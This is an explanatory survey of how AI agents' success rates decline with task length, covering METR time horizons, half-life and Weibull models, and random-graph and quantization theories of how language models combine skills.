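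In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an AI agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, as a radioactive sample decays over time. In this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time. The half-life equals ln 2/λ, where λ is the agent's constant failure rate per minute of task. Task length is measured in the minutes a skilled person would need, however long the agent takes.

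Ord was interpreting data from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a curve to each agent's success rate against the time people took. An agent's 50% *time horizon* is the human completion time at which its curve crosses 50%. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

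The half-life is one explanation for why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. On Ord's account, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. He took the reasonable fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks, all of them required, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. His account is the product model with human time in place of the number of steps.

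### Comparing the 80% and 50% horizons

Because the half-life model has only one adjustable number per agent, any two horizons test it. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. METR's original suite of 170 tasks gave these results:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
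| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

Ord judged the first of these ratios to be within the margin of error. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), on the forum LessWrong, relayed METR's figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Any single row could be noise. *The Autonomous Frontier* gives the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and at the bottom of that range the ratio would be 0.25. But all four ratios are lower than the half-life model predicts. Kwa and colleagues also found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the model predicts about three times.

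METR's way of fitting the data might be responsible. It doesn't measure the two horizons separately but reads both from one fitted curve,

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. The ratio is then 4^(−1/β), so it depends only on β. If an agent really had a constant hazard rate, a curve of this form that matched the true slope at the 50% point would give a ratio of about 0.37. The shape of the curve therefore doesn't explain ratios below 0.32.

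The details of the fit matter more. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted the same kind of curve to METR's published runs, but with different weights and rules for including tasks. Its slopes for o3 and GPT-5 on the original suite imply ratios of 0.27 and 0.29, much closer to the half-life's prediction than METR's 0.22 and 0.18. METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026. A ratio as low as 0.09 for one model is therefore weak evidence about how that model fails.

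### Other curves through the same points

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives a different account that doesn't involve steps. It treats the time a human needs for a task as a measure of the task's strength as an opponent, like a chess player's Elo rating. In the simplest version, the odds of success are h to t. An agent with a one-hour horizon completes a two-hour task a third of the time, compared with a quarter under the half-life model, and its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. This is METR's curve with β = 1. It matches METR's ratios better than the half-life model does, but it doesn't describe failure part-way through a task.

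Ord himself gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which survival analysts use when the hazard rate may change with time:

success rate = e^(−(t/c)^κ).

Here c sets the scale, and κ = 1 gives the constant rate. The hazard falls over time if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Every model had a κ significantly below 1, mostly around 0.6, and it changed little as models improved. The human contractors had a κ of about 0.37.

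These curves agree near the middle and diverge at the ends, as they do for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 20-hour tasks | Success on 100-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 3 h 13 min | 9 min | 25% | 0.1% |
| Odds of h to t | 2 h 30 min | 6 min | 33% | 9% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1 h 31 min | 31 seconds | 35% | 6% |

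Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull gave horizons at 99% reliability that were about a twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that the 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

### Whether the risk falls within a task

The title of Ord's second piece describes what happens during a task, but the curves only compare tasks of different lengths. Tasks vary in difficulty per minute, and this alone can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over the whole collection is 91 minutes and its 80% horizon is 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22, though its risk of failure stays constant within each task. Most of the long tasks it completes are from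 the easier half, so its failure rate per minute seems to drop with length.

Ord had pointed this out in a footnote to his first paper. He made the same point about METR's human contractors, who completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At 12 hours they completed more than 20%, while a constant failure rate would give 6%. They may have been better than AI agents at repairing mistakes, or the graph may have combined results from people of different ability.

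METR's tasks vary in difficulty for AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every run, six runs at a task would all have had the same result only 3% of the time.

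Zhao proved that any curve of METR's form with β at or below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, but hazards that rise within each task can also produce it. The curve therefore can't show how the hazard changes during a task, and neither can a Weibull fit with κ below 1.

Repeated runs at the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant as a task goes on. If it is, two runs at the same one-hour task expose an agent to the same total risk as one run at a two-hour task of the same kind, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run does. This stays true when the hazard differs from task to task, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If risk falls during a task, the second hour of a long task is safer than a fresh first hour, so the chance that both short runs succeed is lower than the chance that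 the long run does, and it is higher if risk rises.

By the same reasoning, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the single-run horizon. Zhao cites a reanalysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4 on average, which points towards rising risk. Zhao's own estimates partly agree. No model's 95% interval lay wholly on the side of falling risk. When Zhao compared runs launched at different times, the interval lay wholly on the side of rising risk for all five leading models in the original suite, but for only three of the five leading models that could be tested this way in METR's newer suite. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only the tasks with measured human times, this was true for none of ten models.

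Another possible explanation for the result is that long tasks may be harder per minute as well as longer. Success would then drop faster than the half-life allows, even if the risk of failure stayed constant during each task. METR's definition of a task makes this likely, since it excludes work that people could easily split into independent pieces. For example, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Ord's retraction is therefore sound as advice about which curve to use, but the claim that agents become less likely to fail as they proceed lacks support. Testing that claim would require running agents on versions of the same task that differ only in length.

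### A chain with a known number of steps

Sinha and colleagues built such a task by giving a language model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. It doesn't need to plan or recall any facts from training. A step counts as correct if the model updates the total correctly, even if the total it started from was wrong, so an earlier mistake doesn't automatically make step 50 count as an error.

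They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, fell below 50% success within 15 turns, whereas a model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models kept going for longer, even though there was little room to improve on the small models' single-step accuracy. The models were also much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them than when they had to do both. This suggests that combining the two tasks adds errors of its own, although multiplying the two success rates would account for some of the gap.

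Accuracy on individual turns fell as the chain went on, so the formula was wrong to treat p as constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. Even when they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attributed to the length of the text. This drop mostly disappeared in larger models. Those with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free record.

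When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers instead, accuracy at turn 100 dropped further, and more errors led to a larger drop. Even the largest models were susceptible. They call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

However, self-conditioning doesn't explain why these chains failed so early. Sinha and colleagues counted a chain as successful only if it contained no mistakes, so a chain failed at its first mistake, when the model had no earlier errors to imitate. Self-conditioning matters on tasks where an agent can still recover, because one error makes another more likely while the agent needs to notice and repair the first.

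Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were as accurate at turn 100 when the record of earlier answers was all wrong as when it was correct, possibly because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models that didn't reason, deleting the earlier turns also helped, but telling them to check their own answers only partly solved the problem.

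Reasoning also lengthened the chain that a model could complete in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words whose values a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time when given them all at once. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, couldn't handle four words, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, handled over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the step formula, GPT-5 made one fatal error in about 9,750 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 made one in about 1,940. Both are more than 99.9% accurate per step, so distinguishing them with a test of single steps would take thousands of questions.

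These models are from 2025. Sums are a favourable case because a model can add the numbers in any order and doesn't strictly need a chain. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning on more realistic agent tasks, including shopping on a simulated website.

### Small errors and present horizons

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of AI models' time horizons, which grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Time horizons should have stopped growing if small errors doomed long outputs.

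The last figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find the upper limit of an agent's ability, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and it has few that are hard enough. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

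METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand, but like METR's earlier ones, they show horizons lengthening.

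Horizons are much shorter in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. If doubling the length squared the success rate, the figures for the longer tasks would have been 21% in October and 5% in March. Halving the odds instead gives 30% and 13%, which is closer. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this slower decline, and the agents did succeed at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. Researchers may also delegate different kinds of work at different task lengths.

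Ramez Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to estimate that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after correcting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while research at a company is messier. Even so, OpenAI's success rates on multi-hour tasks at least roughly doubled in seven months.

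LeCun's formula is correct, but his conclusion follows only if the error rate stays fixed and mistakes can't be undone. Neither assumption has held. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The argument is weakest when the steps are tokens. If an agent wrote 100,000 tokens during a task and any wrong token were fatal, it would need an error rate of about one in 144,000 to succeed half the time. But most poor word choices do no harm, and an agent that runs its program and reads the error message can fix a bad line of code. The puzzle-solving system that made over a million moves without a mistake used a fallible model for every move.

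Compounding errors still matter to anyone who needs near-certainty. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time may be 99% reliable only on tasks that take nine minutes, or half a minute, depending on which curve is right. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

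## Random-graph theories of skill combinations

A long chain of steps mostly repeats a few skills, but a task can also be hard because it combines different skills that a model has rarely or never seen together. Ten thousand skills form about 4 × 10^14 sets of four, far more than any training text could cover. Several theories use random graphs to work out when a model should manage such combinations anyway.

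In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) describe a *skill graph*, a network that links each short text to the skills a reader needs to understand it. They assume that each text is produced by drawing k skills at random and writing something that requires all of them, so the links are random.

One of their examples is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Working out who "they" are takes some grammar, an understanding of "because" and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations. A *cloze question*, here a multiple-choice question added to the text at test time, checks whether the model has understood, for example by asking whether the councilmen or the demonstrators feared violence. The model's *competence* at a skill is its success rate on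 texts that require that skill, and its competence at a combination of skills is its success rate on texts that require all of those skills.

Competence in this sense differs from a subskill's success rate in the product model, because a wrong answer counts against every skill the text requires, even if only one of them caused it. Suppose each text requires eight independent skills that each work 99.4% of the time. About 5% of texts then get a wrong answer, so every skill gets an error rate of about 5%. With this accounting, Arora and Goyal don't have to say what a skill is or how skills combine, but their measure of each skill already includes the effect of multiplying the skills' success rates.

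### Errors that may fall anywhere

Suppose a model gets a share θ of the texts wrong. Since every text has k links, the average error rate across skills is also θ, but a few skills could still account for most of the errors. Training has taught the model something about the skills in these texts, so its errors may well cluster on particular skills, and nobody can say which ones without a theory of training. Arora and Goyal therefore prove a result that holds wherever the errors fall, even if an adversary placed them after seeing the whole network.

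Their theorem guarantees that at least a share 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ. Rearranged, its condition is

H(θ) < kθ × [βα log β + (1 − βα) log((1 − βα)/(1 − α))],

where the logarithms are to base 2 and H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ). The left side measures how many ways there are to place the errors, which for n texts is about 2^(nH(θ)). The right side measures how unlikely it is, for any one placement, that random links would concentrate the errors so heavily on the worst α of the skills. If the right side is larger, such a concentration is so improbable that there is almost certainly no placement that produces it.

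With eight skills per text and errors on 5% of texts, the condition holds for α = 0.2 and β = 3.3, so at least 80% of the skills have an error rate of 16.5% or less. Averaging alone would guarantee a rate of 25% or less for the same share of skills, because if more than a fifth had higher error rates, the average would exceed 5%. The random links therefore improve the guarantee modestly.

They help more when each text needs more skills. With sixteen skills per text, the 16.5% falls to 13%. Arora and Goyal infer that complex text should teach skills better than simple text if the model's loss falls equally fast on both.

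### Joining texts to get combinations

To bring in scale, they take as given the scaling law for Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from DeepMind:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. The constant 1.61 is the floor, and the other two terms make up the *excess loss*. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, increasing both tenfold lowers the total loss by only 7% but halves the excess loss. Arora and Goyal assume that errors on cloze questions track the excess loss, so a small change in total loss can accompany a large change in ability.

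The step from skills to combinations is short:

1. Shuffle the texts and join them in groups of k′. Each joined text requires k′ × k random skills, which form k random combinations of k′ skills each.
2. Count a joined text as wrong if the model gets any of its parts wrong. If it gets a share θ of single texts wrong, it gets at most k′θ of the joined texts wrong.
3. Enlarge the model until θ has fallen by a factor of k′. The error rate on joined texts is now no higher than the smaller model's error rate on single texts.
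4. Apply the same theorem, with combinations in place of skills. The larger model gets the guarantee for combinations of k′ skills that the smaller one had for single skills.

If tenfold scaling halves the excess loss, performance on pairs of skills rises to the level that single skills had before, and another tenfold scaling brings sets of four to that level. Each step multiplies both parameters and training text by ten, so it takes about a hundred times the computation. These gains are lower bounds, and Arora and Goyal say the real gains could be larger.

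The bound k′θ is close to the product model. If 5% of texts have errors and texts are joined in groups of four, the bound allows up to 20% of the joined texts to be wrong, while multiplication gives 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Multiplication is exact here because shuffling makes errors in the parts independent, so k′θ slightly overestimates the error rate. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) has a similar linear bound, in which error grows in proportion to the number of steps when a learner ignores how a task divides into parts.

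Both formulas also imply the usual delay for power-law subskills, meaning that the network has to grow by a factor of k′^(1/a) to hold the error rate on combinations steady. If the error rate halves with every tenfold growth in the network, a is 0.30, and the network has to grow a hundredfold for four skills and a thousandfold for eight.

The weak point is the definition of a combination. Joining two texts adds no question that connects them, so a model can pass the joined text by answering the questions on each part separately. The proof therefore assumes that combining skills adds no difficulty. This matters for Arora and Goyal's most striking claim, that a model can become competent at combinations absent from its training text. In their example with 10,000 skills, a model trained on ten trillion tokens is competent at most sets of eight, though nearly all of the roughly 2.5 × 10^27 possible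 sets were absent from that text. The arithmetic is correct, but the proof counts a model as competent at a set of eight skills when it handles eight unrelated texts in a row.

The link between loss and errors is also an assumption. Arora and Goyal prove only that if the excess loss at some point in a text is ε, there is a rather artificial two-choice question at that point that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). If errors fell only as fast as that bound, halving them would take two tenfold increases in scale instead of one.

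The links between skills and real texts are also unlikely to be random, since a recipe and a court judgment draw on different skills. The theory allows for separate clusters of texts, such as mathematics or news, but it can't predict how quickly the loss falls within each, and so can't predict when any particular ability will appear.

### Asking models for random combinations

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a test. It lists 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens, and 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each question, k skills and one topic are drawn at random, and a model must write a text on that topic that illustrates all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. Another model grades the text, giving one point for each skill and one each for topic, coherence and length. Yu and colleagues tried some of the four-skill questions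 themselves and took over seven minutes on average.

With GPT-4 as the grader, GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of combinations of two skills and 29% of combinations of six. These figures overstate the success rate of a single attempt, because each model had three attempts at every combination and only the best one counted. If the attempts were independent and combinations of the same size were equally hard, GPT-4 would have succeeded on about 61% of single attempts with two skills and 11% with six.

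Yu and colleagues also report the average share of the requested skills that earned credit, counting a text as zero if it was off topic, too long or incoherent. Raising this share to the power k, the number of skills requested, gives the expected rate of full marks if the skills within a text succeed independently.

| Skills requested | GPT-3.5: share of skills credited | Product | Full marks | GPT-4: share of skills credited | Product | Full marks |
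|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 56% | 53% | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| 3 | 59% | 21% | 20% | 88% | 68% | 68% |
| 4 | 54% | 9% | 8% | 88% | 60% | 52% |
| 5 | 51% | 3% | 4% | 86% | 47% | 36% |
| 6 | not tested | | | 84% | 35% | 29% |

The product is close for GPT-3.5 and somewhat too high for GPT-4 with four or more skills. It fits smaller models less well. For LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, it gives 10% with three skills, but the model scored 2%. Even where the product fits, the share of skills credited falls as the request includes more skills, from 75% to 51% for GPT-3.5. So independence may be a fair approximation for the stronger models, but each skill gets harder when the model has to fit in others.

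The LLaMA-2 family allows a rough test of the scaling prediction, because its members share the same training text. On Skill-Mix, scores collapsed at two skills for the model with 7 billion parameters and at three for those with 13 and 70 billion. The predicted doubling in the number of skills for a tenfold increase in scale assumes that training data grows along with parameters, but every LLaMA-2 model was trained on two trillion tokens. The Chinchilla formula therefore gives the largest model an excess loss only 1.4 times smaller than that of the smallest, which would move the collapse from two skills to about three. I wouldn't make much of this agreement, because the formula was fitted to another family of models, whole numbers of skills are a coarse measure, and the 13-billion model scored 5% on three skills while the 70-billion one scored 2%. The theory is also about understanding texts,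 whereas Skill-Mix tests writing.

Grading is a bigger problem. When LLaMA-2-70B graded its own texts, it gave full marks on 90% of skill pairs, while GPT-4 gave the same texts full marks on 28%. LLaMA-2-70B also graded smaller models in its family too generously. Using human graders did not solve the problem, because the grades from five language researchers differed from one another more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades.

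Some models earned points by naming a skill in the text instead of just using it. Withholding those points cut GPT-3.5's score on combinations of four skills from 8% to 1%, and GPT-4's score on combinations of six from 29% to 19%. With the 17 most common skills also removed, GPT-4 scored 8% on six skills and 12% on five. This fits Arora and Goyal's prediction that models learn to combine frequent skills sooner.

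Yu and colleagues argue that even 12% is too high to be explained by copying. They estimate that at most 7% of the five-skill combinations could have appeared in a large public collection of web text, based on how often the remaining skills and topics occur in it. But they checked only pairs of skills when testing whether skills occur independently in text, and GPT-4's actual training text is unknown.

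### Teaching a model to combine

A more direct test of the product model is to improve the single skills and see whether combinations improve with them. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues did this in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), using LLaMA-2-13B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They fine-tuned both (trained them further) on nearly 14,000 texts in which GPT-4 had successfully illustrated one, two or three skills. Texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The other 48 skills, including logic, common sense and reasoning about other minds, appeared only one at a time.

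The table gives LLaMA-2-13B's rates of full marks, with the square of the single-skill rate as the product model's prediction for two.

| Fine-tuning texts | Literary and rhetorical: one skill | Two skills | Product | Other skills: one skill | Two skills | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 17% | 27% | 46% | 28% | 21% |
| One skill each | 87% | 15% | 76% | 87% | 43% | 76% |
| One or two skills | 88% | 50% | 77% | 95% | 75% | 90% |
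| One, two or three skills | 89% | 51% | 79% | 96% | 78% | 92% |

After practice on single literary and rhetorical skills, success with pairs of skills went from 17% to 15%, whereas multiplying the single-skill rates predicted a rise from 27% to 76%. Adding examples of pairs then more than tripled the success rate for pairs, although the single-skill rate hardly changed. This is strong evidence against the premise that combining skills adds no difficulty, though the length limit explains part of the shortfall, because the test allows only one sentence whether it asks for one skill or two.

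If combining skills is a further subskill, it should carry over to other tasks, and to some extent it does. Practice in combining literary and rhetorical skills raised success on pairs of other skills from 43% to 75%, while success on those skills singly rose only from 87% to 95%. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues call what the model learned a "meta-skill". Its size varies with the skills being combined, however. After practice with pairs, the observed success rate was 65% of the product of the single-skill rates for literary and rhetorical pairs and 83% for the others.

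The results also go beyond Arora and Goyal's theory. Models trained on texts combining at most three skills got better at combining four, and on the full list of skills LLaMA-2-13B's success rate rose from 1% to 15%. The theory covers only combinations no larger than those in the training texts, and it links progress to scale, whereas this model stayed the same size. The results do support the theory's prediction that texts requiring more skills teach more. Training on 8,000 texts, some of which combined three skills, led to 11% success on four skills, compared with 1% after training on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills.

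Because GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the results, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus regrade a sample. The pattern was the same, but the scores differed. On combinations of three skills, the fully fine-tuned model scored 57% under Claude's grading and 33% under GPT-4's. They trained each model only once per set of texts, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

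In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on Skill-Mix, with GPT-5 as the grader. Without changing the model's weights, they trained a few artificial words for each of two skills it performed badly, modus ponens and statistical syllogism. With both sets of words in the prompt, the model usually showed both skills in one text, though the training had never combined them.

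They also fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to transform strings of digits, for example by sorting them and then adding one to each. The product model fits these results much better. On nine-digit strings, Qwen2.5 got single operations right 84% of the time, so the product model predicts 70% for two in a row and 59% for three. Qwen2.5 scored 75% on two, 74% on familiar sets of three and 58% on unfamiliar ones. Unlike metaphors in a single sentence, these operations don't compete for space, and Qwen2.5 had practised applying several in sequence.

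### Theories with a threshold

In Arora and Goyal's theory, competence improves gradually, without a threshold at any scale. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, derive a threshold by linking skills to each other. Two skills are linked if they appear together often enough in the training text and the model has already acquired the simpler skills that both depend on. Nayak and Varshney assume that combining is transitive, so a model that has seen skill A with skill B, and B with C, can combine A with C. The model can perform a task if a path of links connects every pair of skills that the task needs.

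Random networks have a well-known property that makes this abrupt. When skills have fewer than one link each on average, the network consists of small, separate clusters. Above one link, a single cluster, the *giant component*, starts to take in a sizeable share of all the skills. With c links per skill on average, that share γ satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−cγ).

The only solution is zero until c reaches 1. At c = 1.5 the giant component contains 58% of the skills, and at c = 3 it contains 94%.

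The model succeeds if all m skills that a task needs are in the giant component, so its success rate is at least γ^m. For five skills, this is 7% at c = 1.5 links per skill and 74% at c = 3. This is the product model again, with each skill's success rate equal to γ, the probability that it is in the giant component. The threshold stays at c = 1 for any number of skills, but multiplication delays the visible rise. Success reaches 10% at c = 1.05 for a one-skill task and at c = 1.6 for a five-skill task. The five-skill task reaches 90% only at about c = 4, so the rise is fairly gradual on this axis too.

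The theory's curves look more like a step when plotted against model size. Two skills are linked only after they have appeared together a minimum number of times, so most links between skills of similar difficulty form at about the same model size. Much of the sharpness therefore comes from the assumed minimum. Tasks that mix skills of varied difficulty give a smoother curve, and tasks that draw on separate groups of easy and hard skills give several rises with plateaus between them. Because a suitable mixture of skills can produce any of these shapes, the shape of one benchmark's curve is weak evidence for the theory.

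Transitivity is the boldest assumption. Under it, a model can combine any two skills in the giant component as reliably as if it had seen them together, even though the path between them typically has more than a dozen links in a network of 1,000 skills with 1.5 links each. The fine-tuning results suggest otherwise, since LLaMA-2-13B often failed to combine pairs of skills that it performed well separately. Nayak and Varshney improve on Arora and Goyal by deriving, rather than assuming, the rule that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. But they leave out training time, so their theory can't predict when in a run a skill or a link appears.

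### Predicting the shift in an artificial language

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) tested a threshold theory in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* by observing training directly. They built an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man" and "telephone", and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. Its grammar sets the order of the parts of speech, and its *type constraints* determine which properties each entity can have, so a man can walk but a telephone can't. They trained a GPT-style network to write sentences in this language, unscramble sentences, and write sentences containing given words.

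Learning came in three phases. After about 100 training steps, the network wrote grammatical sentences. At about 1,000 steps, it went from almost never matching subjects, verbs and objects correctly to doing so perfectly, and soon afterwards it improved at unscrambling and building sentences. Its accuracy at matching entities with descriptive properties, such as "tall", stayed slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes until around step 10,000. It then rose in proportion to the logarithm of training time, reaching 30% to 35%.

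The theory concerns this last phase. Training text shows only some of the valid pairs of entity and property, so the network has to infer the others. If a man and a lawyer share some properties, a property seen only with the man probably applies to the lawyer too. Percolation theory studies when random links, here the observed pairs, join into one large cluster. With E entities and K properties, this happens at about √(EK) observed pairs. If the number of observed pairs grows in proportion to training time, quadrupling the number of properties should double the time before the climb begins.

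Lubana and colleagues found this when they varied the number of descriptive properties. The curves for descriptive matching lined up once they divided training time by √K. As the theory also implies, the extra properties did not change when the model learned grammar and verb matching, because neither depends on them.

The formula predicts how the transition shifts better than where it occurs. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, it gives a threshold of about 4,000 pairs. The network received a fresh batch of sentences at every step, so by step 10,000 it had very probably been trained on many more pairs than that.

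The prediction also failed for unscrambling descriptive sentences, a composite task. The time before the network began to do this grew as K^1.5, so quadrupling the number of properties multiplied it by eight instead of the predicted two. When Lubana and colleagues doubled the number of entities, that exponent rose to nearly 2, while the exponent for descriptive matching stayed at 0.5. They have no explanation yet, but suspect that unscrambling also depends on other mechanisms the network has to learn.

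Percolation doesn't account for the most abrupt change in these runs either. In the theory, the large cluster grows steadily from zero once the network passes the threshold, which fits the slow improvement in descriptive matching. But the matching of subjects, verbs and objects went from near zero to perfect at about step 1,000. Unscrambling, the composite task, improved only after that, as the product model predicts, but at least one of its subskills had itself improved in a jump.

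## Skills learned as all-or-nothing units

If a network can go from almost never matching subjects and verbs to always matching them, perhaps subskills don't improve smoothly at all. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that learning consists of such jumps, because a network's knowledge comes in discrete units, or *quanta*, each of which it has either learned or not. A quantum might be a single fact or a small procedure, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The average loss on text still falls smoothly because it combines a great many small jumps.

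### How jumps add up to a power law

The model makes three assumptions. The first is that prediction divides into quanta. The second is that some quanta reduce the loss more than others and networks learn the most useful ones first, so a larger network gets further down the same list. The third is that the use of quanta follows a power law. The share of text that uses the i-th quantum on the list is

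pᵢ = i^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where α is positive and ζ(α+1) is the sum of i^(−(α+1)) over the whole list, which makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose that each piece of text uses just one quantum. Its loss is L₀ until the network learns that quantum and L∞ afterwards.

1. When the network has learned the first n quanta, the text that still has the higher loss is the text that uses a later one. The average loss is L(n) = L∞ + (L₀ − L∞) × Σpᵢ, with the sum running over all i greater than n.
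2. An integral approximates the sum of i^(−(α+1)) beyond n, and gives n^(−α)/α.
3. The average loss is therefore L(n) ≈ L∞ + Cn^(−α), with C = (L₀ − L∞)/(αζ(α+1)).

With α = 1, for example, 61% of text requires the first quantum, 15% the second and 7% the third. A network that has learned the first ten quanta lacks the one it needs on 5.8% of text, and a network that has learned the first hundred lacks it on 0.6%. Learning the 101st lowers the loss from L₀ to L∞ in one step on the texts that require it, but those texts are only 0.006% of the total, so the average loss hardly changes.

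To turn this into a scaling law for parameters, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same amount of a network's capacity. Then n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). For training data, they assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a quantum. A training set of D examples contains about Dpᵢ that use the i-th quantum, so the last quantum learned has Dpₙ = τ. This makes n proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The exponent is smaller for data because later quanta are rarer, so doubling the number of quanta learned requires 2^(α+1) times the data but only twice the parameters.

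If the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often text uses it, the exponent for training steps is also α/(α+1).

### Adding losses and multiplying probabilities

Predicting most text presumably requires more than one quantum. Michaud and colleagues borrow two terms from genetics, calling a prediction *monogenic* if it depends on a single quantum and *polygenic* if it depends on several. The loss on a monogenic prediction should drop once, at the scale where the network learns the quantum. The loss on a polygenic prediction should drop each time the network learns one of the quanta, so the improvement is spread over many scales.

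This can be consistent with the product model, although the two seem to conflict because needing more subskills in the product model keeps a task's success rate near zero for longer. Losses add when success rates multiply, so both models can describe the same prediction. Suppose that a token depends on five quanta and that each one triples the probability of getting it right.

| Quanta learned | Loss (−ln p) | Probability of the correct token |
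|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 11% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 33% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% |

The loss falls in equal steps, but the probability stays below 10% until the model learns the third quantum, and two-thirds of its total increase comes with the fifth.

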